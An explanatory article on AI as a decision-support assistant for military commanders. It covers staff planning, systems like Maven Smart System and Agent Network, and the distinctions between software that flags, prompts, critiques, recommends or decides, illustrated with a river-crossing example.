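# AI as an assistant to human commanders in command and control

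## Command, control and the place of an AI assistant

Command and control (C2) is the authority to decide and give orders in an armed force, together with the people, procedures and systems through which the force carries out those orders and its headquarters monitors the results. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in C2 mainly as decision support systems, which are software that gathers, sorts or analyses information for a person who decides. People disagree about how far such software should go. One modest answer is that it should point out a piece of data, ask whether the person has considered it, and leave the decision to them.

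In "command and control", command is the authority held by one person, who also answers for the outcome. Control is the system of reports, maps, radio nets and routines through which the commander's headquarters learns whether its units are carrying out their orders.

Military writers divide war into three levels. If a government wants to drive an invader out of a province, that aim is strategic. At the operational level, headquarters plan and run the campaign, deciding which river crossings to seize, in what order and with whose fuel. A battalion that fights for one of the bridges is at the tactical level. An assistant that asks questions has the most room at the operational level, because staffs there plan over hours and days and have time to look things up, unlike a crew with a missile coming at it. The operational level is also difficult for software. *AI for Military Decision-Making*,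 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warns that no system can remove the uncertainty in a question like "What will the enemy do?"

### From reports to an order

No commander can read everything that reaches a large headquarters. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that armies deal with this by dividing the work among a staff, whose sections each handle part of the information and pass judgments up to the commander. The staff's basic tool is the running estimate, a section's constantly updated assessment of its own field. A logistics section's estimate might be that the force has fuel for six days, and that a plan needing eight is therefore not feasible. The same article reports an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need, because their staffs show them unrefined data. An AI assistant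 that puts more data on the screen could easily make this problem worse.

Reports become orders in roughly the following steps. The staff sections work reports from units, drones, satellites and allies into their running estimates and into the common operational picture, a shared map display of friendly and enemy positions and activity. The commander states what the force has to achieve. The staff defines the problem, analyses the mission and drafts several courses of action, or possible plans. Officers then wargame the plans, playing out how the enemy might answer each move, and compare them against criteria such as speed and risk. The commander chooses a plan, the staff writes the order, and new reports from the units start the cycle again. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, a From the Green Notebook guide for staff officers, already suggests using a chatbot for much of this,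 from the first problem statement to the written order.

US forces plan their daily air sorties in a 72-hour cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) break into stages in *Beyond Targeting*. Planners develop and nominate targets, match weapons to them, allocate aircraft, and then produce and send out the air tasking order. Much of the data that software would need to speed this up sits in individual units' PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets. In *The Army wants its units to use more data*, Myers (2026) reported in November that many Army units are still not built to use more data.

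Data gets lost on its way up to commanders. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, as saying that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they lacked analysts. In an interview quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that he used to spend about 97 percent of the time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. His figures should be read as a rough recollection, but both men describe a headquarters that already holds relevant information that nobody has read. A prompting assistant is meant for this situation.

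### The principle, and what officials say

In its simplest form the principle is that the system asks whether the operator considered a given piece of data, and the person decides.

In the river example, the staff has chosen the northern bridge. Two days ago a neighbouring unit filed an engineer's report that gives this bridge a lower weight limit than the plan assumes. An assistant built on the principle would flag the report and display a prompt asking whether the planner has taken it into account. The planner might open the report and change the plan, or might carry on because engineers have since reinforced the bridge. In both cases the assistant has only flagged and prompted. It would have made a recommendation if it had displayed "take the southern bridge".

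At a large headquarters, the operator (the person at the screen) is usually a staff officer, like the planner in this example, and the commander decides on what the staff brings forward. A prompt from the assistant therefore reaches the commander only if someone on the staff judges it worth passing on.

When American officers talk about checking, they mostly mean the opposite, a person questioning the machine. Breaking Defense (2019) quoted an Air Force general, Kumashiro, on the human who looks at the data and an algorithm's results and asks, "does this make sense?" Similarly, in October 2026 Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, called trained people the best means of detecting bad data and the flawed conclusions that come from it, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026).

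Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general who ran the service's command-and-control programmes, has given the fullest reasons for limiting AI to narrow uses. At a September 2025 conference covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that operators can still form a good idea of what the results of such uses should look like, and so can second-guess them. In February 2026, in the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, he said that if the task gets too complex too fast, people lose the intuition for whether an output makes sense given the input. On the same panel, Shannon Pallone, who buys command-and-control systems for the Space Force, gave an example from her own programme, which had to remove the automation from a system because battle managers could not understand why it had produced its answer and their superiors would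 ask them. She did not regret starting with automation, and expected to restore it once operators could explain its reasoning.

Cropsey's argument fits prompts well, although he was not arguing for them in particular. A question about one named report is about as narrow an output as a machine can produce, and the planner can open the report to see whether it matters. His test does not help when the system gives no prompt, because the planner then has no output to second-guess.

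David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, sets a much more permissive standard than the principle. He told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill ...", the kill chain being the process of finding and striking a target. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. Software that ranks the targets, picks the aircraft and drafts the plan could still count as support, provided a person with real judgment approves the strike.

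US Special Operations Command uses gentler language. In National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*, Melissa Johnson, an acquisition official at the command, says of AI that "it's not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it". Her examples concern the mental burden of mundane work, not the choice between two plans. Her commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, was more guarded about lethal force and said that troops "have to be very careful" in how they use AI to deliver it. Neil Thurgood, a retired general who used to direct the Army's office for rapid capabilities, told a symposium in Honolulu that AI is there to assist the commander in making better and more timely decisions, according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026).

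All of these people agree that a human decides. They barely specify how much the machine may do beforehand, and the systems now in service do a great deal.

### What headquarters use in 2026

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision support system by six functions. It takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets them build their own displays and reports, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its knowledge base with others, and connects directly to existing systems. As an example of the second function, they describe a system that highlights unusual enemy behaviour for a commander in charge of a whole region, assesses the risk and suggests ways to deal with it. The definition does not distinguish between flagging the behaviour and suggesting a response, which is close to recommending one.

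Maven Smart System is the best-known case. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a single map display that drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. Up to this point the system is flagging targets, which is fairly close to the principle. But the operator also uses the same screen to order a strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, and the operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator then gives the order and watches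 the effect.

In an often-quoted result from exercises with Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This is impressive, even though it compares exercises with a war. The result concerns manpower and tempo, and does not show whether anyone considered more of the relevant data before deciding.

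Maven is expanding from targeting towards the work of operational staffs. A March 2026 memo from the deputy secretary of defense set out to make it a program of record, which gives it a stable line in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that every combatant command, the top tier of US military headquarters, already had it. By September, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the department was adding logistics, readiness and budget data. The war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps now requires its units to use a new app for situation reports, and the app will be part of Maven. If that works, software will be able to search the reports that arrive at the start of the planning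 round.

Maven also contains language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In Palantir's demonstrations, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions in plain English and receives information and proposed courses of action. Anthropic's Claude still powered these functions when CSIS wrote its account, although the company and the Pentagon had fallen out in early 2026 over limits on Claude's use. By then, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and DefenseScoop has since described a plan to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The model that answers an operator's questions could therefore change while the interface stays the same.

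GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a web portal that gives defence personnel access to commercial chatbots. It began with Google's Gemini and has added tools from OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) counted a million users and nearly 40 million requests at one point in 2026, and Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, put the total at 1.5 million users by August. Staff have also built more than 100,000 software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, describes mostly routine office work on unclassified networks. A chatbot responds only when prompted, so a planner could ask it what a draft plan overlooks, but would first have to suspect that the plan overlooks something.

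Agent Network comes closer to keeping watch for the planner. The Pentagon announced it in June 2026. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the network. According to the release, the network does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department promises rigorous testing but gives no results in the release. Defense One's report on the launch (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

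A prompting assistant would need just this kind of continuous scan, but the network's options go beyond prompting, since an option is already a proposal. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports officials as saying that the network will recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The CDAO summarizes the network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

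Some headquarters already let AI write the first draft. In November 2025, US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order with three AI tools, and staff verified what the tools produced. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) quotes an organiser describing the method as "AI generated, human curated". The division of labour is not fixed. Army Cyber Command's commander said in October 2026 that humans check all of its AI agents' work for now, but according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he also said that his headquarters reviews daily and weekly what the agents may do alone.

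The trade site iHLS describes a command assistant that is closer to the principle. The product filters battlefield data and highlights "critical information requirements", the unknowns that can decide whether an operation succeeds. A trade site's description is weak evidence of how well the product works, but it does show that someone is building software around what a commander still needs to know.

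The pattern is similar outside the United States. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that Ukraine's Delta system and Israel's Gospel and Lavender combine intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. In the division of work described in an article in The Jerusalem Post, AI filters the information, ranks the threats, classifies the targets, builds the common operational picture and generates the courses of action, while the commander "remains the sole decision-maker".

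## The difference between flagging, prompting, recommending and deciding

Officials who agree that a human decides may still have very different systems in mind. Software can highlight a report, propose a route or send out an order, all with a person present. The differences are easiest to see when the situation stays the same and only the software's output changes.

### Six ways to handle one engineer's report

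The river crossing example can be extended with some invented figures. An army corps, a formation of several divisions, wants to move an armoured brigade over the river tonight. Its staff has planned the crossing at the northern bridge, starting at 22:00, assuming the bridge can carry 80 tonnes. At 16:00 an engineer team reports that shelling has cracked a pier and the limit is now 50 tonnes. The brigade's tanks weigh about 65 tonnes each. A southern bridge could carry them but would add three hours to the move. The engineers' report arrives with several hundred others, and the planner responsible for the crossing has not opened it.

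| Role | What the software displays or does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A coloured mark beside the report in the planner's list: "May affect tonight's crossing." | Opening the report, working out why it matters, finding a response |
| Prompt | "The engineers' 16:00 report gives the northern bridge a limit of 50 tonnes. The plan assumes 80. Have you considered this report?" | Judging whether it matters, finding a response |
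| Critique | "The plan sends 65-tonne tanks over a bridge with a 50-tonne limit. The crossing is not feasible." | Accepting or rejecting the criticism, finding a remedy |
| Recommendation | "Move the brigade over the southern bridge." | Accepting it, rejecting it or looking for a third option |
| Order awaiting veto | The software drafts an order for the southern bridge and sends it at 18:00 unless someone cancels it. | Noticing in time and stopping it |
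| Order | The software orders the brigade to the southern bridge and then informs the staff. | Countermanding the order, if there is still time |

A flag is a mark on a piece of data to show that it may matter to the decision. It needs no reply, and a busy operator can scroll past it. A prompt is a question that the operator has to answer or dismiss, typically whether they have considered a named piece of data. A critique goes further because it is a claim that something is wrong with the operator's own plan, and that claim may be false. If the engineers are already reinforcing the pier, for example, the critique in the table is mistaken, but the prompt is still a fair question.

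A recommendation is an option that the system proposes as the one to choose. Deciding means committing the force to an option, so that it goes ahead unless someone intervenes. By this definition, an order that the software will carry out unless the staff veto it is already the software's decision. It is still a decision even though the staff can reverse it, just as a colonel's decision is still a decision even though a general can reverse it.

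A genuine prompt, unlike a recommendation, can be fully answered with "yes" whatever the person has chosen to do. If the planner replies, "Yes, I have seen it, and we are keeping the northern bridge," that fully answers the prompt but refuses the recommendation.

Flagging, prompting, recommending and deciding are kinds of output, and one product can produce several of them. In *Extending CA with AI COAs for Wargaming*, Runde, Godin and Blais (2021) outlined a "cognitive assistant" for Marines who coordinate artillery and other fire support. It would monitor, advise, or act on its own within set limits, and one of their research questions was how it should switch between these modes. They reviewed the literature and watched a training exercise in California, but the assistant remained a concept. They took the central problem to be that people do not know what information they are missing,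 so they do not know to ask for it. They proposed software that sends operators information without being asked. A flag, a prompt or a recommendation could all do this, so readers can learn little about a product's role from the label "assistant".

Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from satellites, radars and other sensors, has a feature that fits the definition of a flag. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's claim that operators can set rules in advance and receive a notification when incoming data satisfies one. A planner could set such a rule for any change to a bridge on the route. The same product answers questions in plain English and elaborates on recommendations, so it too covers more than one row of the table.

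Lists of military AI uses tend to sort them by subject, which hides whether the software flags, prompts, recommends or decides. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that governments and companies have proposed into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Under planning, a single entry covers both generating courses of action and red-teaming them, which means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. These help a staff in very different ways, because the first gives planners a course of action to approve, while the second gives them objections to their own plan.

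### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have tried for decades to put such roles in order. The best-known attempt came from a study of underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, with the computer taking on more or less of the work. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version with ten levels:

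1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer suggests many ways to do the task.
3. It narrows them down or ranks them.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out that one if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts and informs the human only if it determines that it should.
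10. It does everything and ignores the human.

The lower half of the bridge table fits the scale easily. "Move the brigade over the southern bridge" is level 4, the order awaiting veto is level 6, and the order that the staff hears about afterwards is level 7. The flag and the prompt do not fit anywhere. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 2 it already suggests ways to do the task. The prompt about the engineers' report helps a great deal but does not suggest a way to cross the river. It does not fit because the scale measures who handles the options, while the planner lacks a fact.

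*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. One system might automate almost all of the data collection and analysis and leave the decision and the action to people. Another might do very little analysis but decide and act automatically, like a thermostat that measures only the temperature and switches the heating on or off.

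To produce the prompt about the bridge, software has to complete the first two stages, acquisition and analysis. In acquisition, it receives the engineers' report. In analysis, it finds the figure of 50 tonnes in the text, recognises that "northern bridge" in the report is the bridge in the plan, and compares the new limit with the 80 tonnes that the plan assumes. The planner then selects a response and acts on it. A flag can require much less. A search for the words "northern bridge" would be enough to mark the report, although it would also mark a report about the bridge's new guard roster.

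A prompt therefore combines a lot of automation in analysis with none in selecting a decision. A system that leaves more to people can be harder to build. A crude rule such as "if the limit drops below the vehicle's weight, redirect the column to the next bridge" reaches level 7 with a few lines of code. Generating a sensible question about the same report is harder, because the software has to connect a sentence in one document with an assumption in another.

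Critiques do not fit neatly into the model. Its stages run from information to action, each done by a person or a machine, but in a critique the software analyses a choice that a person has already made. Wood and colleagues use a different sequence, the American colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In their account, decision support systems sort intelligence and build a coherent picture in the first two phases, and can then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action to streamline the third. A prompt like the one in the bridge example belongs to orienting, and a ranking of possible crossings belongs to deciding.

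Some researchers doubt that such frameworks help designers much. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, question whether levels of automation predict much about how people and machines will perform, and say that the idea suffers from "a crisis of confidence". Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. Critics also object that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, when a planner who receives a good prompt arguably has more control over the crossing than before. The objection about prediction seems right, since a designer who knows that a prompt sits at the analysis stage still cannot tell whether planners will read it. But the stages are useful as a vocabulary, because two people who both favour "decision support" can use them to find out whether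 they mean the same thing.

### Software that criticises a plan

Software that comments on human plans dates back to at least the early 1980s, when Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale, built ATTENDING for anaesthetists. The anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and the intended anaesthetic. The program then produced a few paragraphs about the risks of that plan and reasonable alternatives. The doctor had to form a plan before using ATTENDING, whereas other medical programs of the period worked out a diagnosis or treatment themselves.

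This order of events defines a critiquing system, software that comments on a person's plan or conclusion instead of proposing one first. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a study for the Canadian defence research agency, contrasts it with an ordinary expert system, which takes in a description of the problem and computes a solution. A critiquing system takes in both the problem and the user's solution, and outputs a critique.

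Irandoust gives two reasons why a critiquing system might suit a military headquarters. First, an expert system needs a clearly specified problem, and many problems are not clearly specified. A critic can work with partial knowledge. For example, it can spot that a bridge is too weak without knowing how to plan a corps operation. Second, users who receive a finished solution have to accept or reject something they did not help make and may not fully understand. Irandoust's agency planned to follow up the study with a critiquing system for courses of action, intended to improve how Canadian staffs work through military problems.

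Much of this thinking goes back to Barry Silverman, who studied critics as a remedy for human error. He and a colleague defined critics as programs that report what they find wrong with the user's judgement and knowledge. He also insisted that criticism should be a "mutual exchange of viewpoints" between expert and program, and that users should keep a say over which knowledge stays in the system. Critics have also been popular in design work, where they are milder. They look for ways to improve a drawing without treating each one as evidence of the designer's limitations. The prompt about the bridge is milder still, since it does not report an error.

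Irandoust distinguishes two methods by which a critic can evaluate a plan. An analytical critic checks the plan against rules or known facts, such as "no vehicle may exceed the limit of a bridge on its route". A differential critic works out its own solution and comments on where the user's plan differs. Suppose a differential critic's solution uses the southern bridge because of its load limit, its wider approach roads and the firmer ground on the far bank. Its comments on a plan that uses the northern bridge will all favour the southern one, and a planner who tries to satisfy them one by one will end up at the southern bridge without anyone having recommended it. A prompting assistant that works analytically has no solution of its own to favour, so it can raise problems with either route, such as the northern bridge's load limit or a fuel shortage on the southern route.

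Irandoust also reports the suggestion that people tolerate criticism better from a computer than from a colleague, because it stays private between user and machine. That may be true of an anaesthetist using a program alone, but it would not be true in a headquarters that logs every prompt and answer, where a general might later read that the planner clicked "considered".

#### The blood-bank experiment

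The best-known experiment on critiquing comes from blood banks. Before some transfusions, laboratory staff must reason from test results to identify which antibodies in a patient's blood could attack the donor's cells. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave medical technologists four such cases. One group worked with a critiquing expert system, and a control group had no decision support. The group with the critic had a lower misdiagnosis rate across the four cases. If the program had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance fewer than five times in a million (p < 0.000005).

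This is strong evidence that the critic helped, but a p-value does not measure how much. Because the control group had no software support, the experiment cannot show that critiquing was the reason, or that a critic beats a program that announces the right antibody. The experimenters also knew the correct answer to each antibody case, whereas a corps staff choosing between two bridges may never learn whether the other bridge would have been better. Guerlain and colleagues called their study one of the few to evaluate critiquing.

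Intelligence agencies are interested in the same approach. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, which aims to improve analysts' findings and arguments by evaluating and challenging their conclusions. They present it as an example of a narrowly scoped system, which they consider easier to test and harder to misuse. They contrast it with early demonstrations of language models as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone.

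### Evidence for and against

In 2023 Tim Miller, a computer scientist unconnected with ATTENDING, proposed a design he calls evaluative AI. His paper, *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticizes the usual design, in which a system gives a recommendation and then explains it. Miller argues that the explanation only justifies the machine's choice, and that people either accept it or ignore it without thinking much about the alternatives. In evaluative AI, the person names the hypotheses or options, and the system supplies evidence for and against each, including those it would rate as unlikely.

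For the river crossing, the planner would enter "northern bridge" and see the shorter route and better cover listed in its favour and the engineers' report against it. Entering "southern bridge" would show its higher load limit and the extra three hours. The system would not total the points for and against. In the terms of the 2000 model, it automates analysis and leaves selection to the planner, as a prompt does. But a prompt appears when software has found something, while an evaluative display appears only when a planner decides to examine an option, and a planner who regards the northern bridge as settled may never open it. The two designs would work well together, with a prompt directing the planner to the display.

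Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who received evidence for and against a hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than those who received a recommendation. They also ignored the machine slightly more often when it was right. The study did not involve military planners, but a trade-off in the same direction is plausible for them too.

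A display of evidence can also burden the person reading it. *Criticality* (2026), which presents a tool for examining assumptions and evidence with the help of a language model, began with a study of five professional decision-makers. They found that the models' outputs were overwhelmingly long, lacked grounding in evidence and left assumptions unstated. A study of five people can help a designer decide what to fix, but it supports few broader conclusions. Still, a planner with six hours until the crossing would probably also find two columns of twenty points each overwhelming.

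### Where the definitions come under strain

Real interfaces do not come labelled, and some of them look like one role while working as another.

A ranked list may or may not be a recommendation. If the planner asks for all bridges within 40 kilometres sorted by load limit, the software is only answering the question. The planner knows what the order means and may well pick the third bridge. If the software instead ranks the bridges by an overall score of its own, it is presenting the top entry as the one to choose, so the list is a recommendation with alternatives. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts all ranking of options at level 3, one step short of recommending, which seems too low for the second list. Maven's ranking of aircraft for a strike could be either kind, depending on whether the operator sorts by distance or fuel, or the algorithm combines them. Putting the engineers' report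 at the top of the planner's inbox is a flag, because it concerns what to read and leaves open what to do.

Whether a default is a recommendation or an order depends on what happens if the planner does nothing. Suppose the order form opens with "southern bridge" already in the route field. If the form stays on the screen until the planner sends it, the default is a recommendation, and a fairly strong one, since only changing it takes effort. If the form sends itself at 18:00, the same default is an order that goes out unless the planner vetoes it, though the screen could look the same until then.

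A filter that hides reports is the hardest case, because it produces no output to classify. Suppose the software scores the engineers' report as routine and leaves it out of the planner's list. The software has not recommended a bridge, and the planner, unaware of the report, will go ahead with the northern one. One could argue that this is nothing special, since human staffs also filter reports for their commanders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that combines sensor data into a common picture for commanders. It argues that the system does not directly recommend or decide, and that although the system influences what commanders think, so might every piece of information a person takes in.

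That argument works for a picture that people can inspect and query, but it is weaker for a report that has been hidden from them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated highlighting as a lower degree of automation than filtering because highlighting leaves the raw data in view. A filter that hides the engineers' report decides, at the acquisition stage, what the planner gets to know, even though it decides nothing about the bridge. How far such decisions shape the final one is a separate and partly empirical question. For the definition, it makes sense to ask whether the planner can still reach the hidden reports and knows the rule that hid them. The triggers in MetaConstellation would meet the second condition, because the operators write the rules. A prompting assistant has to meet both conditions, since it asks about a handful of reports and does not mention hundreds of others.

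A question with only one acceptable answer works as a recommendation. If an assistant asks, "Are you sure you want to send 65-tonne tanks onto a bridge that is about to collapse?", no planner can reply "yes" and carry on without sounding reckless, so the question fails the test of whether "yes" is a full answer. Wording can also influence a planner less obviously. Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the basic problems of decision support and cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. For example, "the southern route delays the brigade by three hours" and "the southern route gets every tank across by morning" could describe the same move.

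The prompt in the table avoids most of this by giving the report's time, its figure and the plan's figure, with no adjectives. The facts still count against the plan, since 50 is less than 65, but they leave the planner more than one answer. The planner might know that engineers will have propped up the pier by 21:00, or might send the lighter vehicles north and only the tanks south, or wait a day. "Move the brigade over the southern bridge" would have covered none of these, and the software may have no data on any of them.

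## How a system can find data that the operator has not considered

Before an assistant asks a planner about a report, it has to pick that report out of thousands and have some reason to think the planner has missed it. Besides a good search engine, this requires a record of what the plan depends on and a way to infer what the planner has already considered from the little evidence of their thinking that the computer records.

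### From a plan to a question

Suppose an army corps will draw its supplies through a captured port. The plan is for the port to unload 4,000 tonnes a day from day 5. The corps uses 3,500 tonnes a day and will have 6,000 tonnes in stock on the morning of day 5. On day 2, a salvage team reports that a sunken ferry blocks one of the port's two berths and that clearing it will take until the morning of day 9. Dependencies like this occur throughout a campaign plan.

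Software can compare the salvage report with the plan only if it stores the plan as a list of assumptions. In military planning, an assumption is something the staff treats as true without proof because it cannot continue planning otherwise. A useful entry records the claim, any figure in it, the decision that depends on it, and its source and date. The 4,000 tonnes will probably be in the logistics annex, but the staff may not have written down that both berths are open, because it seemed too obvious. A language model can suggest unwritten assumptions by listing what must be true for each step of the plan to work. A planner can then delete any that make no sense.

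Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that asking an AI system for the best course of action bypasses the work of framing the problem and identifying assumptions. He wants leaders to ask which assumptions a system makes visible, and to use it to find out where teams disagree. In his example, an adversary declares a three-day exclusion zone at sea near an island chain, and a commander has to give the president options, from contesting the zone to staying outside it. If an AI system supplied the courses of action, they might carry the assumptions of a single service without anyone noticing. The article is an opinion piece and includes no trial, but it does suggest that an assistant could compare the navy's and the air force's assumptions and prompt the commander about the differences before any new report came in.

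The next step is to link each assumption to the reports that bear on it, and armies already do part of this by hand. A US commander approves a short list of critical information requirements, which cover what the commander needs to know about the enemy, the terrain and the commander's own force to make particular decisions. The staff breaks each requirement into indicators, which are observable signs, and tells units where and when to look for them. If the commander asks whether the enemy will mine the approaches to the port, one indicator might be minelayers leaving a certain harbour, and the staff would assign a drone unit to watch it. Software can follow this chain backwards. When the drone unit reports that two minelayers have sailed, the software can trace the report to the indicator, then to the requirement, and finally to the decision about when to bring in the supply ships.

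These links are useful because the commander has chosen what matters, but they cover only what the commander thought to ask. Runde and colleagues worried about operators who do not know what information they lack, and the person who writes the requirements may have the same problem. An assistant therefore needs a second set of links that start from the assumptions. Even if nobody made the state of the berths a requirement, software can still match the salvage report to the plan by the name of the port, the dates and the word "berth".

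Once the software has matched a report to an assumption, it can check whether they conflict. With one berth the port would unload about 2,000 tonnes a day, half the planned figure, so the salvage report conflicts with the assumption. The software then has to calculate whether the shortfall makes the plan infeasible. The force's stock would fall by 3,500 − 2,000 = 1,500 tonnes a day, so 6,000 tonnes would last 6,000 ÷ 1,500 = 4 days, until the morning of day 9, when the salvage team expects to reopen the second berth. The plan would still work, but the force would have no stock left if the divers needed another day, so the software should ask the operator about the report rather than call the plan infeasible.

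Software can also look for assumptions that no report supports, or whose latest support is too old. A designer has to set a separate age limit for each kind of fact, because a month-old survey of a harbour's depth is usually fine, while a month-old position for an enemy brigade is close to worthless. These checks are simple to run because they need little more than dates, but they produce vaguer prompts. A prompt such as "No report on berth 2 since May" shows the planner what information to look for but does not provide a report to read.

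The hardest step is estimating whether the planner has already considered the report, which the software must do before displaying anything. If the planner probably has not, the software writes the question. For the port, it could read: "According to the salvage team's report of day 2, 14:00, a wreck blocks one berth until day 9. The plan assumes 4,000 tonnes a day from day 5. Have you considered this report?" The prompt should include the source and time because the planner may know, for instance, that the same team sent a correction at 16:00. A link should open the report at the right line so that the planner can check the prompt in seconds.

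### Opened, seen, understood, weighed

People say that a planner has "considered" the salvage report when the planner has opened it, seen the line about the berth, understood that it halves the unloading rate, or weighed that against the other reasons for using the port. An assistant that confuses these meanings will ask about matters the planner settled yesterday, and will display nothing about a report that somebody opened and closed without taking it in.

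Logs are good evidence that somebody opened a file, and when, but poor evidence of anything else. A planner may know about the ferry from a conversation with the salvage officer without opening the report. At a large headquarters, it also matters whose log the software checks, because the logistics section may have studied the report while the planner who sets the date of the attack has never heard of it.

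Eye tracking comes closer to showing what a person has seen, because it records where the eyes rest and for how long. But people can look directly at something and not notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than the growths, into the last scan. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. Eye tracking is better at showing that a person has not read something. If the planner's eyes never came near the line about the berth, the planner has not read it there.

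A written rationale can show that a planner has understood a report. Someone who had missed the point would be unlikely to write "We accept 2,000 tonnes a day until day 9 and will run down our stocks", but could easily write "noted". Chatbots weaken this evidence, because staff officers already use them to draft plans and orders, and a planner could just as easily use one to write a rationale for a report that the planner has not read.

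Weighing is the hardest to observe. Even an honest rationale is limited evidence of it. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) showed that people often misreport what influenced their choices and give plausible reasons instead. A better test is to vary the fact. An assistant could ask how late the second berth would have to reopen before the planner chose another port. An answer such as "day 10, because by then we are out of fuel" shows that the report bears on the choice. If no delay would change the plan, the planner either has a very strong reason for using this port or has given the report no weight, and a colleague might want to find out which. In an experiment, researchers can also give the report to half of the teams and compare their decisions, but a working headquarters cannot rerun its campaign to make that comparison.

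The software has to work from whatever traces it has, so its estimate can only be a probability. Suppose that planners take in 70 percent of the reports of this kind that they open. When they take one in, they change the plan or write a comment 80 percent of the time, and when they do not, they do neither. Two hours ago the planner opened the salvage report, and since then has neither changed the plan nor commented. The probability that the planner took it in is now

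(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.14 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.32.

The probability that the planner has considered the point was 70 percent when the planner opened the report, but it falls to about 32 percent after two hours without a reaction. These percentages are also invented, and a real system would have to learn them from its own users. Still, the example shows the problem with treating an opened report as a considered one, because a system that did so would display no prompt here, although the planner has probably missed the point.

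### USS Vincennes and the TADMUS programme

The US Navy took up this problem after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Men in the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights its ship, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout and transmitting a civilian identification code. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch of the missiles.

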